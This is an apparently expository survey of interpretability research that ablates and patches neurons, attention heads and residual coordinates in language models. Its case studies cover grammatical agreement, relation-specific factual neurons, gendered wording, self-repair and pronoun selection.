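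A mechanism this small should be able to hold only one grammatical number at a time. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the number of "boy" occupies the unit until "knows", which leaves nowhere to store the number of "farmer". As predicted, the network did worse than chance on inner verbs like "watches". Italian speakers also found these verbs hard but performed above chance.

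These number units come close to having a single grammatical function, but the experiments tested only agreement and would have missed any others. A transformer has less need for such units because its attention heads can access the subject directly from later positions.

### Grammar units in seven transformers

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for grammar units in seven open transformers with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Their sentences came from BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 minimal pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

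The units in this study are coordinates of the residual stream, recorded after every layer, and not MLP neurons. Gemma 3 4B, for example, has 34 layers and 2,560 coordinates, which makes 87,040 units. For each phenomenon, the selection took three steps:

1. Record each unit's activation at the last token of every sentence, ignoring its sign.
2. Calculate a t-statistic, which measures how far apart the averages for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences are, relative to the spread within each group.
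3. Keep the 1% of units with the highest t-statistics, or 870 in Gemma.

To check that the selection wasn't picking up noise, Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran it separately on two halves of the sentence pairs. Depending on the phenomenon, between 63% and 95% of the selected units were the same in both halves, compared with the 1% that two random selections would share. When they randomly labelled half of a set of grammatical sentences as ungrammatical, the overlap was also about 1%.

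They then selected units on one half of the pairs, set them to zero and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 points for the same number of random units. Most of this drop came from Gemma, which lost 20.91 points, and Mistral, which lost 12.72. DeepSeek lost only 0.76 points, and the remaining four models lost between 3.92 and 5.54. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average loss is 3.9 points.

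Switching units off didn't cause significantly larger losses for phenomena with more consistent units, so how reliably units responded was a poor predictor of how much the model depended on them.

The gap between selected and random units also depends on how many units the experimenter removes and what replaces their activations. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

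| Method | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| Set 0.5% of units to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| Set 1% of units to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| Set 5% of units to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| Set 1% of units to an average | 7.88 | 5.82 |

Removing 5% of the residual stream's coordinates damages the models so much that the choice of units hardly matters. The last row is more surprising, because replacing activations with their average is supposed to do less damage than setting them to zero. In five of the models, average activations are so close to zero that the two methods give almost the same pattern of losses. The extra damage from random units therefore probably comes mostly from GPT-2 XL and Gemma, where the results of the two methods differ more.

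### What the types of agreement share

Kryvosheieva and colleagues next compared the selected units across phenomena. Three of BLiMP's 12 categories concern agreement: between a determiner and its noun ("these cars"), a subject and its verb, and an anaphor and its antecedent ("themselves" and "the girls"). The table shows the average share of units that two phenomena have in common.

| Type of agreement | Same type | Other types of agreement | Other grammar |
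|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject-verb | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Anaphor | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

In the other nine categories, phenomena of the same type shared less than 14% of their units. Quantifier phenomena shared only 2.1%, slightly less than they shared with the rest of grammar, even though linguists group them together. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, and the most general one, in Gemma, was selected for 52. Agreement seems to draw on a partly shared pool of units, and most other phenomena have largely their own. The results therefore fit neither a set of general grammar units nor a separate set for each rule.

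As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentences grammatical. Units that responded to this change made up 13.3% of the agreement units. This overlap is smaller than the overlap between different types of agreement, and the researchers conclude that agreement units mainly capture syntax. But it is larger than the overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena, so some of these units may respond to a change of word as much as to a broken rule.

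In Gemma, different types of Russian agreement shared 22% to 26% of their units, compared with 16% to 19% for agreement and other grammar. The Chinese evidence is weaker, because the units for matching a noun to its classifier (a word that Chinese requires after a numeral) overlapped less with those for other types of agreement (0.5%) than with those for other grammar (2.1%). On average, types of agreement in English shared 10% of their units with those in Russian and 2.2% with those in Chinese. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax tended to share more units for subject-verb agreement (correlation 0.46).

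In a separate analysis, Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected coordinates from the outputs of attention and MLP blocks instead of the residual stream. For agreement, most of the selected coordinates came from MLP outputs. Attention outputs were more common for phenomena such as filler-gap dependencies, which link a word like "what" to the place in the sentence where its answer would go. They suggest that MLPs deal more with local dependencies and attention with distant ones.

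Each of these coordinates in an MLP block's output is a sum of contributions from thousands of neurons, so the same coordinate can be selected for two phenomena that depend on different neurons. Overlap between coordinates therefore can't show whether other types of agreement also use the 200 or so MLP neurons in Arora and colleagues' subject-verb circuit.

### Neurons for factual relations

Ablation can help to show whether a neuron serves a single fact or a relation, regardless of the entity. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether neurons serve relations in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. They used 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive, a person's mother and a star's constellation.

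For each relation, the researchers set aside 50 facts for testing and used the rest to select neurons, with no entity in both groups. A typical prompt was "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:". They kept the selection prompts that the model answered correctly and mixed them with four times as many prompts about other relations. For each neuron, they ranked all these prompts by the neuron's average output and scored the ranking by its average precision.

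If only two prompts in the mixture concern the right relation, and a neuron ranks them first and third, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the second. The average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. A neuron that separates the relation perfectly scores 1, and an unrelated neuron scores about 0.2, because a fifth of the prompts concern the relation. The 3,000 neurons with the highest scores became the "relation-specific neurons". They make up 0.36% of the candidates in the 7B model and 0.23% in the 13B model.

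Liu and colleagues count the outputs of all three weight matrices in an MLP block as neurons. Two of these matrices, including the gate matrix, hold the detecting vectors of gated neurons, so each of their outputs is half of an MLP neuron in the usual sense. The third produces the coordinates of the block's output. Selecting neurons only from the gate matrix gave results similar to selecting from all three, while selecting from either of the other two alone had weaker or less consistent effects.

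Setting the 3,000 neurons to zero clearly reduced accuracy on the test facts for most relations, while setting 3,000 random neurons to zero changed little. The test facts were about entities not used to select the neurons, so the neurons can't be storing only the facts that identified them. They could still be responding to the wording, because the selection and test prompts used the same templates. Translated prompts partly test for this. Setting the neurons selected in English to zero also reduced accuracy in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese for most relations. In the 13B model, however, removing the neurons for a landmark's country destroyed accuracy on that relation in English but not in German.

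### Cumulative damage and interference

Removing the 3,000 neurons for a relation reduced its accuracy to zero in only one case, a landmark's country in the 13B model. Removing more neurons lowered accuracy much faster for some relations than for others. In the 7B model, removing 50 neurons cut accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, while removing 50,000 still left accuracy on people's occupations at about 20%. Liu and colleagues suggest that relations with fewer possible answers depend on fewer neurons.

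Liu and colleagues tested whether the later neurons in the ranking simply hold the facts that were lost later. They took 103 prompts that the 7B model answered correctly without the top 1,000 neurons but wrongly without the top 3,000. They then restored the top 1,000 and removed only the other 2,000. The model failed on just 25 of the 103 prompts. It answered the other 78 correctly with either group removed and failed only when both were gone, which Liu and colleagues call a cumulative effect. If a fact were stored in a fact cell, removing the group that contained the cell should be enough to lose the fact.

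Facts that appear more often in training data seemed more likely to survive the ablation. Llama 2's training data isn't public, so Liu and colleagues counted documents that mention both a fact's subject and its object in Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens. For most relations, facts that survived were more common there than facts that didn't. The difference was statistically significant for the 13B model (p = 0.03) but not for the 7B model (p = 0.11).

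Many neurons appeared in the lists for more than one relation. In the 7B model, "father" and "mother" shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, and "occupation" and "sport position" shared 297. Two random selections of the same size would share about 11. The overlap between "father" and "mother" is hard to interpret because the two relations had many of the same people as subjects, mostly celebrities. Other relations had almost no subjects in common, so shared subjects don't explain their overlap.

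Liu and colleagues examined whether relations share neurons because they involve the same concepts. They selected neurons for concepts such as "company" and "city", using prompts with other relations, and compared them with the relation neurons. In the 13B model, the neurons for a company's chief executive overlapped with those for "company", and the neurons for its headquarters overlapped with those for "city". Two relations may therefore share neurons because both concern companies or places. Most neurons, though, were selected only for a relation or only for a concept.

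Even when two relations shared many neurons, removing one relation's neurons did not always reduce accuracy on the other. Removing the neurons for an athlete's sport greatly reduced accuracy on the athlete's position, but removing the position neurons had little effect on accuracy for the sport, even though the overlap is the same in both directions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model has to identify the sport before it can work out the position. Some ablations improved accuracy on another relation. In both models, removing the neurons for a company's chief executive slightly improved accuracy on its headquarters, and in the 7B model, removing the neurons for any one of five other relations improved accuracy on people's mothers.

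The experiment's design allows for this mismatch. Average precision selects neurons whose activity correlates with a relation, so a shared neuron may be active for two relations but useful for only one. It could even push the model towards the wrong kind of answer for the other, in which case removing it would help. Each ablation also removes all 3,000 neurons selected for a relation. "Occupation" and "sport position" each have about 2,700 neurons that the other lacks, and removing these could account for any damage to the other relation.

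The patterns also changed with model size. Removing the neurons for a landmark's country improved accuracy on the landmark's continent in the 7B model but reduced it in the 13B model. Models trained on the same data can evidently divide the same facts among their neurons differently.

### Masking neurons for gendered wording

The studies so far removed units to make a model worse at something. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) removed MLP neurons to change a model's wording. The study gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B sentences with feminine, masculine and neutral wording, such as "she", "he" and "they" with matching nouns. It assigned each neuron to at most one category by combining three measures of how much more active the neuron was on that category than on the others. On the larger of the study's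 two datasets, most of the selected neurons were in the first three layers.

The researchers then asked each model to rewrite sentences in a particular gender while switching off the neurons for the other two genders. They left the neurons for the requested gender alone, so any change came from switching off the others.

Most of the changes were in the intended direction but small. On the larger dataset, feminine words as a share of all words rose by 0.17 percentage points in Qwen and 0.89 points in Llama. With 20-word sentences, the Llama increase is about one extra feminine word in every six sentences. Two older ways of selecting neurons produced larger shifts, often in the wrong direction. One of them reduced the share of feminine words by 3.80 points when the target was feminine.

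The improvement was clearer in human ratings than in the word counts. Two annotators judged that the rewrites had the requested gender 99% and 94% of the time with the neurons off, compared with 85% and 87% in the unmodified models. One of them also judged that the rewrites kept the original meaning less often with the neurons off, in 86% of cases instead of 93%.

The neutral category worked worst. Switching off the masculine and feminine neurons increased neutral wording in only one of the four combinations of model and dataset. You and colleagues acknowledge that their method may select neurons that aren't exclusive to a gender, especially for neutral wording. Because the method assigns each neuron to a single category, the three lists can't overlap, so they can't show whether the model keeps the genders separate.

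### Neurons that separate function words

Grammar can also depend on negative neuron activations, which most labelling methods ignore. The SiLU function in a gated neuron acts on a dot product called the pre-activation. Unlike ReLU, which turns all negative values into zero, SiLU turns −1 into about −0.27 and −6 into about −0.01. Two inputs with negative pre-activations can therefore have different effects on the output.

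Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, studied neurons that use this range. They used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the distribution of each neuron's pre-activations on ordinary text was from a bell curve. The neurons furthest from it, which they call Wasserstein neurons, tend to give very different values to similar inputs. In Pythia 1.4B, neuron 5176 in the second MLP block separates the preposition "for" from the determiner "the". Both pre-activations were negative in eight of the ten token pairs that this neuron separated most.

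Kong and colleagues set only the negative pre-activations of these neurons to zero. Doing this to 2% of the MLP neurons in each layer doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Qwen3 8B required 5% for the same increase. Doing the same to random neurons had much less effect.

A model that predicts text this badly might fail a grammar test for reasons unrelated to grammar. The researchers therefore added a second control. They did the same to the neurons whose distributions were closest to a bell curve, until perplexity was as high as with 1% of the Wasserstein neurons. This took roughly 20% to 50% of all neurons, depending on the model. Performance on BLiMP and a second grammar benchmark fell sharply when the researchers altered the Wasserstein neurons, but stayed largely intact in the control.

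The pattern reversed on eight tests of science, common sense and reading in Llama. Ablating the Wasserstein neurons raised the error rate by about 4 percentage points, while the control ablation raised it by about 11. Neuroscientists call this a double dissociation. It is better evidence of specialisation than a loss of grammar alone, because it rules out the possibility that one ablation was more destructive overall.

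In Llama, the extra prediction errors were mostly on determiners, auxiliaries, particles and punctuation, not on nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. The early layers mattered most. Changing only the first four layers raised the error rate by 20 points on words such as "ever", which normally need a negative or a question nearby.

These neurons still aren't single-purpose. One per cent of the MLP neurons in Llama is about 4,600, and the experiment treats them as one group. Determiners and punctuation occur in nearly every sentence, so a neuron that helps to tell them apart affects almost everything the model writes. This may be why removing so few neurons does so much general damage.

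### When other units make up the loss

Other parts of a model besides backup heads can also make up for an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) showed that when one attention layer is ablated during factual recall, a later layer compensates. It also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the model's most likely next token. The models were trained without dropout, which switches off units at random and could otherwise have taught them to cope with missing parts.

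*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much the rest of a model compensates when a single attention head is removed. If a head directly adds 2 points to a token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.8, the rest of the model has made up 1.2 points. The study compared these two quantities for every head in Pythia 1B over a million tokens and found this self-repair for many heads in the later layers. The repair was incomplete, so ablating these heads still had a small effect, but ranking heads by ablation would place them too low.

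Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating units were active all along, rather than switching on only when other units are switched off. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the answer. In Llama 3 8B, a single MLP neuron, L18/N11065, carried 53% of the difference between the scores for "true" and "false". In the other three models, two neurons carried between 54% and 57%.

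Ahmad and colleagues changed the activation of these core neurons gradually and measured how the contribution of other units changed. They express the change as a dose:

dose = (new activation − midpoint) / (half the difference between the pair)

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false version, so the midpoint is 2. On the true statement, the normal activation of 3 is a dose of 1. An activation of 2 is a dose of 0, which carries no information about truth, and an activation of 1 is a dose of −1, which signals "false". Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, a stronger "false" signal than any false statement would produce, although the experimenter meant only to remove the signal.

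Between −1 and 1, the contribution of many other units followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core neuron, and γ is a fixed slope. In the intact model, where the dose is 1, a unit with own = −0.5 and γ = −1.5 contributes −2, which works against the correct answer. At a dose of 0 it contributes −0.5. An experimenter would see the contribution rise by 1.5 points and might conclude that the unit was compensating for the loss of the core neuron, when it had only stopped counteracting a signal that was now absent.

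Of the 81 units that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the core neurons in this way. They chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion may differ among other units. In a GPT-2 Small circuit that completes sentences with the right name, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed the rule, and all seven were of the opposing kind. They studied only one judgement in the larger models, so it is unclear whether the same account explains the compensation in factual recall or the cumulative effect in Llama 2.

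### Set sizes and missing tests

Experimenters in these studies mostly choose the number of units themselves, because a ranking always has a top 1% or a top 3,000, whether the behaviour depends on ten units or on half the model. Their choice also affects how much sharing there seems to be. Phenomena within anaphor agreement shared 22% of their selected units when Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected 0.5% of the model's units, and 36% when they selected 5%. Liu and colleagues chose 3,000 neurons partly because accuracy on other relations began to fall beyond that point. When they removed 50,000 neurons for company headquarters from the 7B model, accuracy on every relation fell almost to zero, perhaps because some of those neurons help the model produce text of any kind.

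Liu and colleagues measured how removing one relation's neurons damaged other relations, but not how it affected grammar, so a neuron on the list for "mother" might also help with pronouns. Kryvosheieva and colleagues removed the units for each phenomenon and tested the same phenomenon. They did not try removing just the units shared by the three types of agreement, which would show whether the models need those units for all three.

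## Swapping activations: how number and pronoun information travels

Ablation can show that a model needs a unit, but it reveals little about what information the unit carries. Swapping the unit's activations between two sentences reveals more. For example, "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are" differ only in the number of the subject and its verb. If inserting a unit's activation from the plural sentence into the singular one makes the model prefer "are", the unit carries the subject's number or something that depends on it.

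To choose the verb, a model has to detect the number of "key", move this information past "cabinet" to the position just before the verb, and raise the score of the matching verb form. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) follows these three steps in eleven small models from early in training to the end.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues measure a model's preference with the agreement gap, the average over many sentence pairs of the logarithm of a ratio:

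G = average of log [ p("is") / p("are") ]

They calculate it once on the singular sentences, G(key), and once on the plural ones, G(keys). The ratio stays the same way up, so a model that gets both right has a positive G(key) and a negative G(keys). Two further gaps come from interventions on the singular sentence. G_avg is the gap after the experimenter sets a unit to its average activation, and G_swap is the gap after the experimenter gives it the activation it has on the plural sentence. Then:

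necessity = (G(key) − G_avg) / G(key)

sufficiency = (G(key) − G_swap) / (G(key) − G(keys))

Suppose that G(key) is 4 and G(keys) is −4, so that "is" is about 55 times as likely as "are" after "The key to the cabinet". Setting a certain head to its average reduces the gap to 2, so the model still prefers "is" by a factor of about 7. Swapping in the head's plural activation instead brings the gap down to −2, so the model prefers "are" by the same factor. The head's necessity is (4 − 2) / 4, or 50%, and its sufficiency is (4 + 2) / (4 + 4), or 75%. When the two original gaps are equal and opposite, as here, a sufficiency above 50% means that the swap reverses the model's verb preference, at least on average.

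Yao and colleagues call a unit "sufficient" if changing it is enough to change the verb, which is the third of the five claims one can make about a unit. Heimersheim and Nanda use the word differently in their guide. They would treat inserting the plural activation as a test of whether the normal activation is necessary.

### A circuit that shrinks and moves

The eleven models are pythia-1b, which has 16 layers, each with 8 heads and 8,192 MLP neurons, and ten copies of the smaller pythia-410m trained from different random seeds. All have snapshots from throughout their 143,000 training steps. The test sentences have the same form as the one about the key but use people instead of objects, as in "The guard near the doctors". Yao and colleagues used 400 pairs to find units and another 192 to test them.

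A model gets a pair right only if it gives the correct verb the higher probability in both sentences. Up to step 512, all eleven models almost always gave the singular verb the higher probability, so each got less than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000, the median accuracy of the ten smaller models was 96.9%, and pythia-1b reached 99.0%. These figures fell slightly to 91.7% and 94.8% by the end of training, while the agreement gap barely changed in the smaller models and rose from 3.21 to 3.48 in pythia-1b. Judged by their outputs, the models learned agreement within the first 2% of training and changed little afterward.

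Yao and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons at the subject noun by attribution score and counted how many of the top neurons they needed to reach at least 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. The table gives the results for pythia-1b and five of the smaller models.

| Model | Step 2,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-1b | 555 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
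| pythia-410m, seed 1 | 462 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| pythia-410m, seed 6 | 569 | 109 | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| pythia-410m, seed 9 | 472 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| pythia-410m, seed 3 | 491 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| pythia-410m, seed 4 | 446 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

These counts are estimates. The researchers tested only powers of two and interpolated between them, so the difference between 31 and 41 may mean little. But the fall from several hundred to a few dozen is much too large to be an artefact of interpolation.

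In most of the models, the neurons that remained had already been important earlier. All 21 neurons in pythia-1b's set at step 18,000 were among its 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set. Seeds 3 and 4 are exceptions. Their prediction error jumped suddenly during training, and the number of neurons rose again at those points. None of the 12 neurons that seed 3 used at step 50,000 were among its final 30, although its accuracy on agreement had not suffered. Seed 4 did lose much of its ability and had to relearn it, and only one of its 35 earlier neurons reappeared. A model can evidently switch to a new set of neurons for registering number without any lasting change in its grammar.

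The heads changed as well. At step 2,000, pythia-1b relied mainly on head 7 in layer 15 (L15H7), which scored 49%, and L15H2, which scored 31%. The score is the lower of necessity and sufficiency. By step 18,000, L13H7 scored higher than both, and at the end of training it scored 67%, compared with 14% for L15H2 and 4% for L15H7. Neurons that had sent number information through L15H7 came to send it through L13H7. The leading head changed in six of the ten smaller models, and the top three heads changed in all ten.

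Why this happens is unclear. Yao and colleagues suggest that the first circuit forms by chance from features that turn out to be useful for agreement, and that a smaller, more specialised one then develops on top of it. L15H7 could reasonably have been called "the number head" at step 2,000, but not by the end of training.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

For the fully trained pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues built a smaller circuit partly by hand. They started with 21 neurons, most of which had high attribution scores, and dropped three whose removal made almost no difference. The remaining 18 neurons and attention head L13H7 work in three stages.

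The first stage happens at the subject noun, where ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond to plurals. The researchers checked these neurons on 447 pairs of nouns. Neuron 3793 in layer 5, for example, had an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on words that aren't nouns. None of the ten marks a noun as singular, so singular seems to be the circuit's default. This fits the early snapshots, which always chose singular verbs, and the Italian LSTMs that defaulted to the singular when Lakretz and colleagues removed their number units.

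In the second stage, L13H7 carries the information to the position before the verb. It reads mostly from the subject, but by the end of training it also reads from the preposition, so some of the number information must have reached that word by then. The head's output at each position is a list of 256 numbers before it returns to the residual stream. Yao and colleagues used training to find the single direction in this 256-dimensional space that mattered most for the verb. Swapping the activation along that direction alone had a sufficiency of 71%, slightly more than the 68% for swapping the whole head, while swapping everything else in the head had −3%. The head's role in agreement therefore takes up one of 256 dimensions. It is not known what the other 255 do, and they could carry information unrelated to number.

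The third stage consists of eight neurons in layers 14 and 15, at the position before the verb. Neuron 1160 in layer 14 is active when the subject is plural. It raises the scores of "are", "were" and "have" and lowers those of "is", "was" and "has". Neuron 4146 in the same layer does the opposite for singular subjects, and a third neuron also supports singular verbs.

The other five neurons lower the score of the correct verb form relative to the incorrect one. Four are active after plural subjects and one after singular subjects. Setting any one of them to its average widened the agreement gap by 2.7% to 7.0%, and setting all five to their averages widened it by 24.7%, from 3.48 to about 4.34. Researchers who looked only for neurons whose removal damages agreement would miss all five. These neurons resemble the units that oppose the core neurons in Ahmad and colleagues' true-or-false task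 and the late MLP layers that lower the score of a model's most likely next token, so such opposition seems to be fairly common.

The whole circuit has a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. When Yao and colleagues ran the same tests on L13H7 together with every MLP neuron in these layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, they got 83% and 88%. They also left the circuit alone and replaced the activations of all the other neurons in these layers with activations from sentences whose subject had the opposite number. The gap went from 3.48 to 3.54, so those neurons have almost no effect on the number of the verb.

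The circuit is the main channel for number in pythia-1b, but L15H2 and some neurons at the preposition also carry it. The researchers had to leave out the MLP block in layer 0, because setting it to its average at the subject made the model much worse at predicting the verb in general. They suspect that this block constructs the number information that the ten plural neurons pass on. If so, the neurons that look most like detectors are partly amplifiers of a signal from that block, much like the hypothetical "Dublin" neuron N.

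### Two hundred neurons in a larger model

Pythia-1b is small and old by current standards, but the agreement circuit of about 200 MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues found is in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 of them. They used four kinds of sentence, with and without relative clauses and prepositional phrases, and selected neurons on 300 pairs of each kind before testing them on 40 others. Written as formulas, their tests of faithfulness and completeness are:

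faithfulness = (m(circuit alone) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

completeness = (m(all but the circuit) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

Here m is the difference between the scores of the correct and incorrect verbs, and "none" means that every unit is set to its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, if the score difference is 5 in the full model, 1 with every unit averaged, 4.8 with only the circuit intact and 1.2 with only the circuit averaged, then faithfulness is (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.95. Completeness is (1.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.05. The Llama circuit came close to both ideal values.

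Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that neurons were a poor basis for circuits because explaining a behaviour took far too many of them. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to where those researchers measured. Previous comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP block's output, after the down-projection matrix has summed the contributions of all 14,336 neurons in the layer.

The mixing makes a simple mechanism look complicated. Suppose a single neuron in some layer carries the subject's number. Its value vector has thousands of entries, few of them exactly zero, so activating the neuron slightly changes nearly every output coordinate. Capturing the effect therefore takes one neuron before the down-projection but a large share of the coordinates after it. In the experiments, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of output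 coordinates. The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

Arora and colleagues also compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Many researchers adopted autoencoders because they expected these features to be simpler than neurons. Autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits under the usual attribution method, which averages gradients over several steps between two activations. Arora and colleagues then switched to relevance patching, which Yao and colleagues also used. This method treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed at their current values when calculating the gradient, which makes the scores less noisy. Circuits of neurons were then as small as circuits of features from autoencoders trained on the outputs of the MLP blocks.

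This is good evidence that neurons can be a sparse basis for explaining behaviour, and it removes one of the main reasons for assuming otherwise. Neurons also have an advantage over features learned by an autoencoder, because they are parts of the model itself. An autoencoder reproduces the model's activations only approximately, which leaves an error that no feature explains.

### From Dallas to Austin

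Arora and colleagues applied the same method to two-step factual questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. For this question, they kept every neuron whose attribution score was at least 0.5% of the total for the five most likely next tokens. They then picked 23 of the remaining 257 neurons, chosen for their particularly relevant labels, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

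They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a constant between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state". When they suppressed the two neurons in the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. The group therefore seems to carry the intermediate result and not the final answer, which is hard to explain if the model goes straight from Dallas to Austin.

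Neuron L23/N8079 had the highest attribution score in the "say a capital" group. The researchers scaled its activation to between 0 and 2 times its normal value on 50 questions about different cities. In most cases, this change alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas" in the Dallas example.

L23/N8079 works the same way for Texas as for other states, though, so it is a neuron for the step from a state to its capital, not for any one fact. The "Dallas" and "say Austin" groups are also less specific than their names suggest. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the three "say Austin" neurons responds to words that end in "un". Together these neurons help the model produce the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, but none of them stores it.

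### Why a small circuit can still share its neurons

The agreement circuits raise the same issue less visibly. An attribution score concerns only one contrast, such as "is" against "are". If the top 200 neurons account for that contrast, then few neurons matter for it, but the score doesn't measure how many other tasks each of those neurons contributes to. In a model with 1,000 neurons and 50 tasks that each depend on 100 neurons, every circuit would contain only a tenth of the neurons, yet the average neuron would belong to five circuits.

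Several of the Llama neurons appear to have other uses. L31/N5187 is among the top agreement neurons at the position before the verb, but its label lists "There" and "Here" for positive activations and the letter "G" in texts about train stations for negative ones. In their work on factual questions, Arora and colleagues also left out 12 neurons that were active on every dataset and at many positions, because these neurons were not informative about any particular task. Leaving them out is sensible for making a readable diagram, but it excludes the most widely shared neurons from any later count of shared neurons.

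The faithfulness test also helps the circuit by holding the neurons outside it at their average activations over agreement sentences. These averages preserve whatever the sentences have in common, including any information that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons only have to supply what differs between the sentences, so they are not a small grammar module that could work alone.

A direct test would be to examine what the same units do in other tasks. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, made an early attempt at this with multilingual BERT and XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts the next word. Their "neurons" seem to be coordinates of the residual stream, since the 9,984 in multilingual BERT are 13 sets of 768. They changed the coordinates one at a time, giving each the activation it would have if the subject's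 number were different. For each sentence structure, they kept the 30 coordinates with the largest effect on the verb.

In English, different sentence structures shared many of their top 30 coordinates, whether the verb directly followed the subject or a phrase or clause separated them. As baselines, Mueller and colleagues found the top 30 for frequent word pairs, such as "coaxial cable", and for typical descriptions, such as "red apple". These shared no coordinates, or almost none, with the agreement sets, so the agreement coordinates were not simply tracking which words tend to occur together. This is some evidence of specialisation, although two baselines cover only a tiny part of what a language model does.

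The sharing was much weaker across languages. In XGLM, the overlap between English and French was low but above chance, and in multilingual BERT most of the overlaps were not significant. Mueller and colleagues also found opposing effects on a larger scale than in pythia-1b. In multilingual BERT, a small set of coordinates very strongly favoured the correct verb, but so many others weakly opposed it that the model as a whole showed hardly any preference.

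### Choosing between "her" and "them"

A verb takes its number from one noun, but a plural pronoun can refer to a group that the model has to assemble from separate mentions. Dang and colleagues studied this in Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers with 16 heads each, using two sets of 300 openings. The plural set has openings like "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", and the singular set replaces the second person with an object, as in "Mary and her bike". Openings in both sets have the same structure and token length, and can continue with "her". Before patching, the researchers used another 349 prompts to check what affects the choice of pronoun. Changing "and" to "with" between two names of different gender lowered the probability of the plural pronoun, relative to the singular one, by 0.67. Replacing the second name with an object lowered it by 0.86. Experiments with human readers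 show preferences in the same direction.

For the patching, Dang and colleagues kept only the plural prompts on which the model did predict the plural pronoun. They ran the model on one of these, replaced one activation with its value from the matching singular prompt, and calculated the percentage change in the probability of "them":

M = 100 × (p_after − p_before) / p_before

If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.3, M is −50%. A second kind of altered prompt had "with" in place of "and". For both kinds, patching made a considerable difference only at the altered word and at the last token, so the heads appear to act at these positions.

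To separate direct from indirect effects, the researchers also used path patching, which changes one component while holding the components it could act through at their original values. Among the attention blocks, only the one in layer 23 had a direct effect on the pronoun. Working backwards from there, they identified three groups of heads, which are easier to follow in the order in which the model uses them:

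1. **Linking mentions.** L13H6 attends from "her" to "Mary" and from "he" to "John". When the researchers added "them" to the end of the prompt, it attended to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", most strongly to "and" and "sister". Patching this head affected about 25% of the probability difference.
2. **Forming the group.** From the last token, L17H9 attends to all of "Mary and her sister". With the bike, it attends only as far as "her", and with "Mary with her sister", it attends to "Mary" and "with" but hardly at all to "sister". Of the earlier heads, it has the strongest effect on the heads in layer 23.
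3. **Selecting the pronoun.** L23H12 and L23H13 attend from the last token to both "Mary" and "sister" in the plural prompts, with more weight on "sister", and to "Mary" alone in the singular ones. They had the largest effects of any heads. The more attention they paid to the second mention compared with the first, the more the model preferred the plural pronoun (correlations of 0.78 and 0.77).

Dang and colleagues then patched the parts of the selection heads separately. Changing the query at the last token had no effect on the prediction, while changing the keys and values at "sister" caused a large drop. So the queries select for the same thing in both kinds of prompt, but the information at the second mention differs. The two heads share one set of key and value matrices, so changing the keys or values affects both.

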